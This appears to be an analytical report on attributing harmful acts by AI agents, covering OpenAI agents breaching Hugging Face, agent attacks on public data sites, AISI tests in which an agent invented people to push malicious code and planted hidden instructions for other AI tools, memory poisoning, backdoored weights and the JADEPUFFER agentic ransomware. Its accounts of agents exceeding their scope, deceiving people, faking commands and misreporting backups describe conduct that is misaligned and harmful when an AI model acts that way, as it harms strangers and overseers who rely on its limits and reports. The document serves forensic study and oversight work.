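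METR's evidence has weaknesses. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts contained commands or results that agents had faked, though the ones METR found were all small, obvious tests. OpenAI could remove non-public information and set the scope of the investigation, which excluded how training had produced the behaviour.

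A group of outsiders later found public traces of the same attack. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, dated 25 September 2026, began with three people at a startup called Parse who had learned that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their product in June. While searching public web services for signs of this, they found scripts that agents had left there in pieces. One script scanned Hugging Face's internal network, and another referred to a server inside OpenAI. The group eventually decoded more than 80,000 scripts and other payloads.

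Hugging Face confirmed that the files matched material from its own investigation. Because an outsider could not have copied files that only the victim had, this is much stronger evidence than the references to the two companies, which anyone could have written after July.

The scripts record what agents tried to run, so they can reveal the agents' aims but are poor evidence of what OpenAI had told them. They also show that the agents searched Hugging Face's internal messages for information about their own evaluation, which a thief would have little reason to do. Before OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face might have used this clue to add a test that went wrong to its list of possible explanations, although the clue would not have identified the developer.

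### Linking traffic to a known group of agents

In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), working with the research organisation Transluce, studied the public logs of a service that scans web addresses for threats. They found tens of thousands of requests that agents had apparently made between November 2025 and September 2026. They had no access to any operator's records.

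Some of these requests were attempts to break into three providers of public data. The targets were the University of New Mexico's digital library on 25–26 May, the statistics site Data USA on 28 May and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 20–21 June. None of the attempts appears to have succeeded, though the public logs are incomplete.

Other researchers had described a group of agents that used public websites to share answers, and OpenAI had confirmed that the agents were its own. Cable and colleagues attribute the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to this group because the targets, tactics and timing matched. They do not directly link the New Mexico attempt to the group.

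Of the three kinds of match, timing is the hardest to explain by coincidence. Thousands of the requests used one distinctive technique, and they dropped off on the same day as the known group's activity. Two unrelated operators would seldom stop on the same day unless something had blocked both of them. Matching websites and tactics are weaker evidence. Two developers could give their agents the same public questions, which would lead both sets of agents to the same websites. Unrelated agents can also share tactics, as the imitation hacking groups built on Claude did when they all began their attacks in the same way.

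Cable and colleagues grade their evidence as higher or moderate confidence. They are more confident about activity from 6 March 2026 onwards. On that date, an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics requested them directly, then tried more elaborate methods as each attempt failed. Simpler requests from November 2025 also sought Thai government data, but the researchers are less sure that the same agents made them. They are more cautious still about whether the agents learned the behaviour during training, saying that the evidence is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

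They inferred the original task from the requests themselves. The agents seemed to be looking up figures to answer ordinary research questions, and they tried to break in only after normal methods had failed. The targets and the order of events suggest that the agents improvised. But the requests would have looked the same if the instructions had said "find this figure by any means available", and OpenAI's confirmation of who ran the agents doesn't show what their prompts contained.

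On the day the study appeared, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI's agents had got into several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. Cable and colleagues think these intrusions probably overlap with the attempt they found.

Zenity Labs' *URL Laundering by Rogue Agents* links a further set of messages to the same group. Most of them share destinations and identifiers with the known activity, and some of the same web services appear in both. The messages also have similar labels, often a word followed by a number. No label occurs in both sets, which Zenity Labs expected because the agents usually made up a new one for each message. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the labels support the link only through their format, and a word followed by a number is a common pattern among people and models. About a third of the messages used the known technique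 on targets that the earlier report had not mentioned, so the case for including them is weaker.

### Tests whose instructions left gaps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in the same month. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents built on seven models had to find protected data in a simulated network. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of these runs took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI noticed on 28 July, when its security team saw unusual data leaving a test system.

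Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used the public messages and accounts it left. The nine runs are therefore not independent observations, and it would be misleading to report that Mythos 5 takes such actions 21% of the time.

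In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. A diagram from AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) describes, suggests that the agent had mistaken the project for part of the exercise. To the maintainer, the agent would have looked like a person with a grudge or a plan, and nothing about the project would have suggested that the attacker was trying to solve a puzzle on a simulated network.

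AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had not told them to keep away from real people or avoid deceiving anyone, because it wasn't clear that models trained to behave well needed such instructions. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without exceeding its scope. The mistake doesn't fully explain the behavior, because agents did the same in some runs with correct instructions.

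AISI published the prompt. A reader's comment on a blog post by the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes a line from it telling the agent not to give up if its first approach fails and to try different methods. An operator who writes this has encouraged persistence but has not ordered the agent to invent false identities.

In OpenAI's account of the same tests, one of GPT-5.6 Sol's two unauthorised actions was to use an access token that another lab's agent had left in public. The token connected agents built on two companies' models, and anyone else who found it could have used it too. Shared artifacts can therefore mislead, even though a shared token would normally be good evidence that one attacker was behind two intrusions.

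Four incidents that Anthropic reviewed resulted from a different kind of mistake. The company's evaluation partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had accidentally connected it to the real internet. An agent in that position may attack a real computer while following its instructions exactly, because the operator ordered the attack without knowing that the target was real. Claude then reviewed 9.2 million other transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and Anthropic reports no other cases as severe as these four.

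| Case | Assigned task | What the instructions established about outside targets |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Exploit a test program | Only the specified flaw counted, and other approaches would fail |
| Public data sites | Apparently, look up statistics | Unknown |
| AISI | Find data in a simulated network | No specific limits on how to use the internet |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Cybersecurity exercises | There supposedly were none, because the agent was in a simulation |

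### Ordering, foreseeing and failing to prevent

People disagree about how to describe such acts. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) uses the phrase "went rogue", which does not appear in OpenAI's announcement of the previous day. But OpenAI wrote in August that agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

Critics think that such language attributes other people's decisions to the models. Schneier (2026) read AISI's prompt and concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. Willison calls the outcome "entirely unsurprising", since AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the filters. One reader of Schneier's post objects that talk of runaway AI helps large companies avoid responsibility for harm.

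Much in OpenAI's August account supports the critics. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them for ways to cheat, and the training reinforced this. The company had also set tasks that its models could not do. Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 that none of the models had solved before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

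Afterwards OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks its surroundings during ExploitGym. It found that this tendency can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs with the harness and system prompt of the public ChatGPT. The operator's set-up therefore made a large difference, but OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so we can't tell from the result which mattered more. OpenAI also doesn't give the underlying rates, and a fall from 50% to 0.5% would matter far more than one from 0.1% to 0.001%.

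But the critics' evidence doesn't show that anyone ordered the attack. The agents' reasoning often described it as outside their task, and a few agents refused to take part. Someone can be responsible for a set-up that made an attack likely without asking for one. The two sides are largely answering different questions, so an investigator should decide separately whether anyone ordered the attack and whether anyone is responsible for the set-up.

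An act was *ordered* if the instructions called for that kind of act against that target. On METR's evidence, the instructions in the Hugging Face case did not call for such an act.

*Foreseeing* depends on what the operator had learned beforehand. According to OpenAI, in late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, they found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of an internal server. They took the server offline and made repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

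Some of OpenAI's staff therefore knew that agents in this test had attacked systems outside their task. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for the response did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication, and nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone predicted an attack on another company. A finding should specify who knew what and when, because saying only that "OpenAI knew" would hide these differences.

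Whether an operator *failed to prevent* an action depends on which precautions were available. OpenAI had software that monitors agents' reasoning, but had not applied it to these tests. The company estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to improve the software. AISI acknowledges that it did not reconsider its policy on internet access quickly enough as models improved.

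A criminal operator could give an agent a vague goal, expecting it to break in somewhere without being ordered to, and later blame the model. The instructions alone would support that story, but the operator's other runs might not. Someone who sees an agent attack a stranger and restarts it with the same instructions can hardly claim to be surprised by the second attack. Investigators should therefore look for earlier runs and for signs that the operator read the results.

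### Planted memories and altered models

An act can also originate with a third party. In AISI's tests, the agent that attacked the open-source project left hidden instructions where it expected other people's AI tools to read and follow them. If one of those tools had followed them and done harm, the source would have been the agent that planted the instructions, rather than the tool's operator or its model's ordinary habits.

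Agents that keep notes between sessions make such interference harder to trace. An outsider can put text on a web page or in a message, and the agent may save it as a note. Weeks later, in a session about something else, the agent reads the note and acts on it. The record of that session shows the agent reading its own note and then attacking somebody, but it doesn't show the outsider who supplied the text. An investigator who finds nothing in the operator's instructions to explain the attack will be tempted to blame the model.

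To avoid this error, the investigator has to trace the note to the session that created it and examine what the agent read just before writing it. As with account names, this means searching for the earliest occurrence, but the search has to extend across sessions. It fails if the software keeps only the latest version of its memory and discards old transcripts. A planted note doesn't necessarily clear the operator, who could have planted it as an excuse.

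Someone with access to a model's weights can also train it to behave normally until a certain phrase or situation appears, and then do something else. An operator may download such a copy and run it in good faith. The cause lies in the weights, so the instructions and everything else in the context can be harmless.

If the model file survives, the investigator can compare its hash with that of the original developer's release. If the hashes differ, the file has changed, possibly for a legitimate reason, since many people publish compressed or specialised versions of models. If they match, nobody altered the file after its release, though somebody could have tampered with the model earlier.

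A replay test can then compare the two copies in the same reconstructed context. If the suspect copy attacks an outside server in 40 of 100 runs and the original in none, the alteration almost certainly accounts for the difference. If neither copy attacks, the result does not rule out the alteration as the cause, because the reconstruction may lack the phrase that triggers the behaviour. When the operator used a hosted model, only the provider can make this comparison.

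Proof that a model was altered does not establish who altered it. The operator may have trained the model or downloaded it, already altered, from a stranger. Download records, training files on the operator's disk and the account that published the altered copy could help distinguish these cases.

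## A worked case: the JADEPUFFER ransom notes

The two JADEPUFFER attacks began on the same server, which ran Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. In the first, which Sysdig reported on 1 July 2026, an agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records in an organisation's database, deleted the originals and left a ransom note in a new table. In the second, reported on 20 July, the agent tried to install ENCFORGE, a compiled program that encrypts about 180 types of file, including AI models. The download failed, and Sysdig doesn't report that ENCFORGE encrypted anything there. Sysdig's researchers fetched a copy from the attackers' server and recovered the text of a second ransom note.

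The first note gives a Bitcoin address and a mailbox at Proton Mail, a privacy-focused email service. The second gives the same mailbox but no Bitcoin address, and says that payment instructions will be sent by email. Neither note includes a price, at least as Sysdig published them. In both cases, a victim who wanted to pay would have had to write to the mailbox, so the extortion depended far more on the mailbox than on the Bitcoin address.

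With no copy of the operator's instructions and apparently no published replay test of either note, an investigator has to work from the artifacts.

### The Bitcoin address

The address, 3J98t1WpEZ73CNmQviecrnyiWrnqRhWNLy, would have appeared in many places in a language model's training data. Bitcoin Wiki's *Invoice address*, Learn Bitcoin's *P2SH (Pay to Script Hash)* and a guide by Bitcoin Design all use it to illustrate addresses that begin with 3. TechTarget's *Bitcoin address* lists nine examples, including all three from the wiki. Writers on Bitcoin have evidently copied these examples from one another or from a common source.

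The address's age is harder to establish. It contains a hash of a script, a short program that sets the conditions for spending the money. Bitcoin has enforced the rules for such addresses since 1 April 2012, according to Learn Bitcoin. Bitcoin Wiki's *Pay to script hash* places the first payment to one slightly earlier, in block 160720 of the blockchain, Bitcoin's public ledger, so this address can't have received money before then. Clark doesn't date the address's first transaction, and the wiki doesn't date its example. An investigator could look up the transaction's date on the blockchain and the example's date in the wiki's page history.

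The order of those dates would help identify the wallet's owner. If the address received money before anyone used it as an example, a documentation writer probably copied it from somebody's ordinary wallet. If the example came first, its author may have created the address and may still hold the keys.

Somebody controls the wallet, because every deposit has quickly moved on to other accounts. But the 46 bitcoin it has received isn't necessarily ransom money, since people sometimes pay documentation addresses by mistake. marijnfs (2017), in *Change bitcoin address in RPC help message*, reported doing so with a different address, which appeared in the help text of Bitcoin's main software. Another developer replied that the address didn't belong to the project. In 2020 a commenter named a probable owner and suspected that person of slipping a working address into the code. A developer had already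 suggested in bitcoin/bips' *Replace invalid example address with bip20 address* (2014) that an invalid example might be better, because nobody could send coins to it by accident.

Mistakes may not explain all the money. If half of the wallet's 737 transactions were deposits, the average deposit was about 0.12 bitcoin, more than a learner would normally risk on a test. One or two large payments could have raised the average, or the owner may use the wallet for ordinary business. Clark doesn't list the amounts. It would be more useful to police to know where the wallet sent the money, because an exchange that received it may know its customer's name.

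### Who could have supplied it

Clark suggested that the model may have recalled the address, or that the operator may have given the agent a wallet that "happens to coincide" with the documentation example. ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'* reports the second possibility simply as a coincidence. An investigator can dismiss a literal coincidence because the address contains a 160-bit hash, which has 2^160, or about 1.5 × 10^48, possible values. If attackers created a trillion new wallets, the chance that any of them would match this address would be about 7 × 10^−37.

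That leaves three ways in which the operator could have supplied the address.

The operator may own the documented wallet, but using it would be a strange choice. Bitcoin Wiki explains that anyone can create a new address for free and should use a fresh one for each payment, because payments are public. If several people pay the same address, one can claim another's payment as their own. An extortionist who used this wallet would also have to tell ransoms from payments strangers sent by mistake, and would connect the crime to the wallet's earlier transactions.

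The operator may instead have copied the example as a placeholder, as the PromptLock researchers did with a different famous address. A placeholder would normally risk losing the ransom, but the risk would have been smaller here because the victim had to write to the mailbox to learn the amount, and the operator could have supplied the real address in the reply.

Finally, the operator may have asked another model for a sample ransom note and pasted the result into the agent's instructions.

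The agent could also have read the address during the attack. It searched the Langflow server for cryptocurrency wallets, and it acted on text that someone had planted on the target. Clark doesn't say whether the address appeared in anything the agent read. Sysdig could check by searching the material it captured for the address.

### A ratio for the address

To calculate a likelihood ratio, let r be the share of reruns in which a model supplies this address when the instructions don't give one. The other figures are assumptions. Among operators who specify a payment address, suppose that one in 100,000 would own this wallet and use it, one in 1,000 would copy the address as a placeholder, and one in 500 would paste an address suggested by a model that also produces this one at rate r. Then

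LR = r / (0.00001 + 0.001 + 0.002r).

If r is 1%, the ratio is about 10 in favour of a default. If r is 50%, it is about 250.

The prior odds compare an operator who left the address open with one who specified it. Most extortionists want to be paid, which favours an operator who specified it. According to ITPro, Clark clarified that a person had set up the infrastructure, found the initial credentials and chosen the victim, so this operator did specify some things. On the other hand, the first attack's handling of the encryption key suggests that the operator gave little thought to collecting a ransom. Two sets of prior odds give these results:

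| Prior odds that the operator left the address open | Probability of a default if r = 1% | Probability of a default if r = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 33% | 93% |
| 1 to 4 | 71% | 98% |

The result also depends on the share of operators who would use this placeholder. If it were one in 50 instead of one in 1,000, the ratios would fall to about 0.5 and 24. With prior odds of 1 to 4, the probability that the placeholder was a default would then be 11% or 86%.

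A replay test could narrow the range for r. The prompt should ask for a ransom note in the form the agent used, a database table with a Bitcoin address column, but should not supply an address. The investigator should separately count this address, other documentation addresses, and obvious placeholders such as "YOUR_BTC_ADDRESS". A model that can reproduce the documentation example exactly may still usually write an obvious placeholder, in which case r would be low.

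The second note has no Bitcoin address, which is weak evidence that the operator doesn't own the wallet, because someone with a working wallet might well have used it again. But Sysdig had publicly identified the address as a documentation example before the second attack, so any operator who read that had a reason to remove it. The omission would be stronger evidence if the attackers built ENCFORGE before 1 July, but Clark doesn't give a build date.

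A default is still the most plausible explanation. Ownership is improbable, and the placeholder and pasted-note explanations both require an operator who bothered to specify an address but not a usable one. This judgment depends on a guess about r, so it warrants little confidence.

### The Proton Mail address

Clark's first report listed the mailbox, the Bitcoin address and the ransom table's name as details that either a model or the operator might have supplied. The mailbox's name consists of one letter and eight digits, unlike the descriptive names that large-scale database extortionists tend to reuse. No threat database, victim forum or abuse report had mentioned the mailbox.

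These facts are only weak evidence that a model invented the address. Any new mailbox lacks a history, and someone who plans to abandon it doesn't need a memorable name. Nobody has measured what email addresses models invent for extortionists, but a descriptive name seems at least as likely as a random-looking one.

The same mailbox then appeared in ENCFORGE. There are 2.6 billion names made of one letter and eight digits, so a model that invented one at random in each attack would almost never repeat it. A model could repeat the name if it were a strong default, which a replay test could check. Clark considers the repeated mailbox the strongest link between the two attacks.

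But Sysdig had published the mailbox in between. An imitator could have copied it from the first report, and so could an agent that looked up JADEPUFFER on the web.

Both attacks came from the IP address 45.131.66.106, which is better evidence, even though Sysdig had published that too. Anyone can copy an IP address into a file, but to carry on an exchange with a server from that address, an attacker must control the machine behind it or have access to a service that sends traffic through it. Clark traces the address to a network in the Netherlands but doesn't say whether it belongs to a rented server, a hijacked machine or a service with many customers.

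If the same attackers would reuse this IP address half the time, and one in 1,000 unrelated attackers would happen to use it, the match would be 500 times as likely with the same attackers as with unrelated ones. If the address belonged to a popular relay that carried one in 20 unrelated attacks, the match would be only 10 times as likely. The return to the same Langflow server adds a little evidence because Sysdig hadn't named its owner, but criminals routinely search the internet for vulnerable servers, so an imitator could have found this one independently.

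Even a firm link between the attacks wouldn't prove that the operator chose the mailbox. A model could have invented it in the first attack, and the agent's saved notes or old scripts could have carried it into the second. The function test makes this less likely. The second note gives no other way to pay, and ENCFORGE contains a public encryption key, so someone with the matching private key could recover the victims' files. Whoever built this scheme made it possible to sell file recovery, but a sale requires someone to read the mailbox.

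No published account shows that anyone uses the Proton address in the ransom notes. Neither of Clark's reports mentions a test message or a reply, and Insurance Journal points out that nothing suggests anyone was watching the mailbox. Proton could tell the police whether the account exists and when it was created. A date before the first attack would be nearly conclusive evidence that the address was the operator's. A date after 1 July would be ambiguous, because any reader of Sysdig's report could have registered an address the model had invented. A reply sent after 1 July would also be ambiguous, unless it included information that only the attackers had.

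Together, the repeated IP address and the design of the second note make it very likely that the operator supplied the mailbox, or at least knew about it and kept it.

### The claimed backup server

Before deleting databases in the first attack, the agent wrote in a comment that their data was "already backed up" to a server at 64.20.53.230. Sysdig found no evidence of any such backup, and the address appeared nowhere else. Trend Micro's analysis of the attack, *The Signs Were There*, describes it as a likely hallucination.

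The claim of a backup is probably false, but the operator could still have given the agent the address of a server for stolen data, which the agent then never used. The address belongs to a real hosting company, but this isn't evidence that the operator supplied it, because most possible IP addresses belong to somebody. Trend Micro adds that the server is on shared infrastructure with an unrelated history of abuse, so earlier complaints about it would probably concern other customers.

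An agent with a designated server would normally try to use it, say in 80% of attacks. The lack of any attempt would then be 1 / 0.2 = 5 times as probable if the operator hadn't supplied the server. The second attack provides a little more evidence against an operator's server, because ENCFORGE can't send data anywhere and the attackers distributed it from a different address.

A third explanation, which neither company discusses, is that the agent found the address of the victim's own backup server in the configuration files and stored credentials it had read. In that case the comment might be partly true, because the victim would have backed up its data there. The victim could rule this out by checking its own records.

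### The lost encryption key

In the first attack, the agent's code generated a random encryption key and printed it once. According to Clark, the code never saved the key or sent it anywhere, so the victim couldn't have recovered the data even by paying. *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) quotes Aaron Walton of the security company Expel, who thinks the failure to store the key is a sign of an amateur.

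The key may not have been lost, however. During the same attack, the agent reacted within seconds to results that its scripts had printed. If the key came back in the same way and the harness kept a transcript, the operator may have a copy and might have been able to sell it to the victim. Clark doesn't explain why the line containing the key would have disappeared when other lines evidently reached the agent.

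In either case, the method looks like the model's decision. An operator who planned to sell decryption would probably have told the agent where to store the key, and the captured code contains no sign of such an instruction. ENCFORGE's public key solves this problem because the attacker can keep the private key on another machine. The operator may have learned from the first attack or from Sysdig's published criticism of it. The operator may also have bought the program or told a model to write proper ransomware.

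The wording of the first note also came partly from the agent. The note says the attackers used AES-256 encryption, but the database function applies the weaker AES-128 unless an administrator has changed its settings. Ransom notes commonly claim AES-256, so either a model or an operator could have included it without checking. Two minutes later the agent replaced the note with one that gave the exact number of encrypted records. That number must have come from the database, so the operator can't have dictated all of the new note in advance.

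### Account names and passwords

The agent created an administrator account called *xadmin* with the password `Xploit@2026#`. When it couldn't log in, it recreated the account with the password *admin123*. It went from the first attempt to a successful login in 54 seconds.

The change of password is some evidence that the model made up the original. The fault was in how the agent had prepared the password for storage, and it could have fixed that while keeping the same password. Suppose an agent would replace a password it had made up in half of such cases, but one from its instructions in only a tenth. The replacement would then be five times as likely if the original was model-made. The operator could have listed *admin123* as a fallback, but the password is so common that the model could easily have chosen it without being told. A person also had very little time to step in and suggest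 it.

The first password's format doesn't show whether the operator or the model chose it, because people use a word followed by a year and some symbols, and GitGuardian found that some models do too. The account name, *xadmin*, is even less informative. The agent kept it when it changed the password, but it would probably have done so whoever supplied the name. The main reason to attribute the name to the model is that many of the operators in Talos's collection left such details to their agents. The name of the table that held the note, *README_RANSOM*, doesn't match those used in known campaigns against the same type of database. That makes an old, ready-made toolkit less likely, but either a model or an operator starting afresh could have chosen the name.

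### The campaign labels

ENCFORGE accepts a task label each time it runs. The agent's script used *gcp_test* for a trial run and *gcp_h1* for the real one. Clark reads *gcp_h1* as a sign that the operator was tracking this machine as a Google Cloud target in a larger campaign.

The other names in the script suggest a simpler explanation. The agent called the temporary containers in which it ran its commands *c1*, *t1*, *r1* and *ch*, apparently for copy, try, run and check. By the same habit, *h1* could stand for "host 1", and *test* describes a trial. The prefix could refer to the victim's machine or to the attackers' server, which was on Google Cloud.

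The agent had some information about ENCFORGE from outside this attack, because its script used the correct options for a program that had never run on the machine. Its context must have included instructions for using the program, or notes from an earlier session in which the agent had helped write it. Those instructions could have included the labels, or just a note that every run should have one. The option to add a label shows that ENCFORGE's author expected more than one run, but the labels don't show that there were other victims.

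If Sysdig later finds *gcp_h2* or *gcp_h3* in an attack on a different organisation, the case for an operator's numbering system will be much stronger. For now, the evidence doesn't clearly favour either explanation.

### The help text and the list of file types

ENCFORGE's users can add file types to its default list, and the help text gives two AI formats as examples, *.lora* and *.ggjt*. Clark takes these examples as evidence that the program was deliberately designed to attack AI systems. But the examples had to be types missing from the default list, which already contains the common AI formats. An author who wanted an AI example would therefore have had to choose a less common one. Clark calls *.ggjt* "legacy", and a coding model could easily have recalled it from old documentation, as could a person who had worked with AI models for a few years.

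No published evidence settles whether a model wrote ENCFORGE. Compilation removed any comments in the source code. A model, the operator or a developer who sold the program could have written the help text.

The default list is better evidence of the aim, because it determines what the program would destroy. Clark names 22 formats for AI models and data among the roughly 180 file types, or about an eighth. The list also includes Apple word-processor documents and Mac password files, which an attacker wouldn't expect on a Linux server, and the Linux version contains commands that work only on Windows. This looks more like an attempt to cover everything valuable, with AI files as an important part, than a program built only for AI systems. An operator might have asked for the AI formats by name, or a model might have included them when asked to cover everything on a developer's computer.

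Clark also thinks the attackers deliberately worded one sentence of the second note so that one payment couldn't help other victims. The sentence tells victims not to share the file because each of them has a unique key. The program creates new encryption keys when it runs, but this copy protects them all with the same public key, so releasing the private key would help every victim of the same copy. The sentence could be a considered policy or a stock threat, and we can't tell which from the program's design.

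At least one apparent choice probably came from neither the operator nor the model. The attackers' server held three identical copies of Python, a common programming language, and the name of one begins with the Greek letter π instead of "py". The copies are version 3.14, and that version's tool for creating a separate Python environment adds a file with this name as a joke about the number. Clark instead describes the name as a classic trick for hiding from software that searches for the word *python*.

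### Why the firms disagree

Sysdig, Trend Micro and Expel reached different verdicts on the first attack:

| Firm | Bitcoin address | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Sysdig | Undecided between the model's training data and a wallet the operator controls | A person set up the attack and chose the victim |
| Trend Micro | A documentation sample that the attacker doesn't control | Nobody at the keyboard between the break-in and the damage |
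| Expel | The operator failed to provide one | A person directed the model and appears unskilled |

Trend Micro and Expel relied mainly on Sysdig's account, so the three reports aren't independent investigations of the victim's systems. Trend Micro also confirmed that the Bitcoin address appears in public documentation.

Trend Micro goes too far in concluding that the wallet isn't the attacker's. The documentation proves that the address is public, which makes it unlikely that the attacker owns it but doesn't rule it out. Trend Micro is still right to advise defenders not to use the address to track the attackers, because most of what they would find probably has nothing to do with JADEPUFFER.

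Scholes reports Walton's concern that coverage of the attack loses sight of the operator. That is a useful corrective, but Walton's claim that the operator is unskilled is less well supported. If the model filled in the address, the operator didn't specify one, but they might have been inexperienced, in a hurry, running a test or aiming to destroy data. The key may also have survived in a transcript.

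Insurance Journal, by contrast, argues that the missing parts may have been deliberate, because an attacker so precise in the technical work would not have been careless about payment. But the technical precision here came largely from the model, so it is little evidence of how careful the operator was. The argument would be persuasive if one person had done everything.

The second attack fits both theories. An amateur could have noticed that the first scheme wouldn't work and fixed it. A careful operator could have tested the break-in first and added a way to collect money later, as Insurance Journal predicted three days before Sysdig described ENCFORGE. Both theories depend on the assumption that the operator decided on the changes, rather than a model asked to improve the attack.

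### A model finding

A written finding for this case could read:

The operator very likely supplied the mailbox or knowingly kept it. Confidence in this judgment is moderate because both attacks came from one IP address, but nobody has shown that anyone reads the mailbox. The model likely supplied the Bitcoin address, the account name and the first password, and likely decided how to handle the first encryption key. It very likely chose the replacement password. The operator likely did not supply the backup server's address. There is a roughly even chance that a model made up the campaign labels, and a roughly even chance that one wrote the help-text example. Confidence in these other judgments is low because the instructions are missing and no replay tests are available. These findings do not identify the operator or implicate the Bitcoin wallet's owner.
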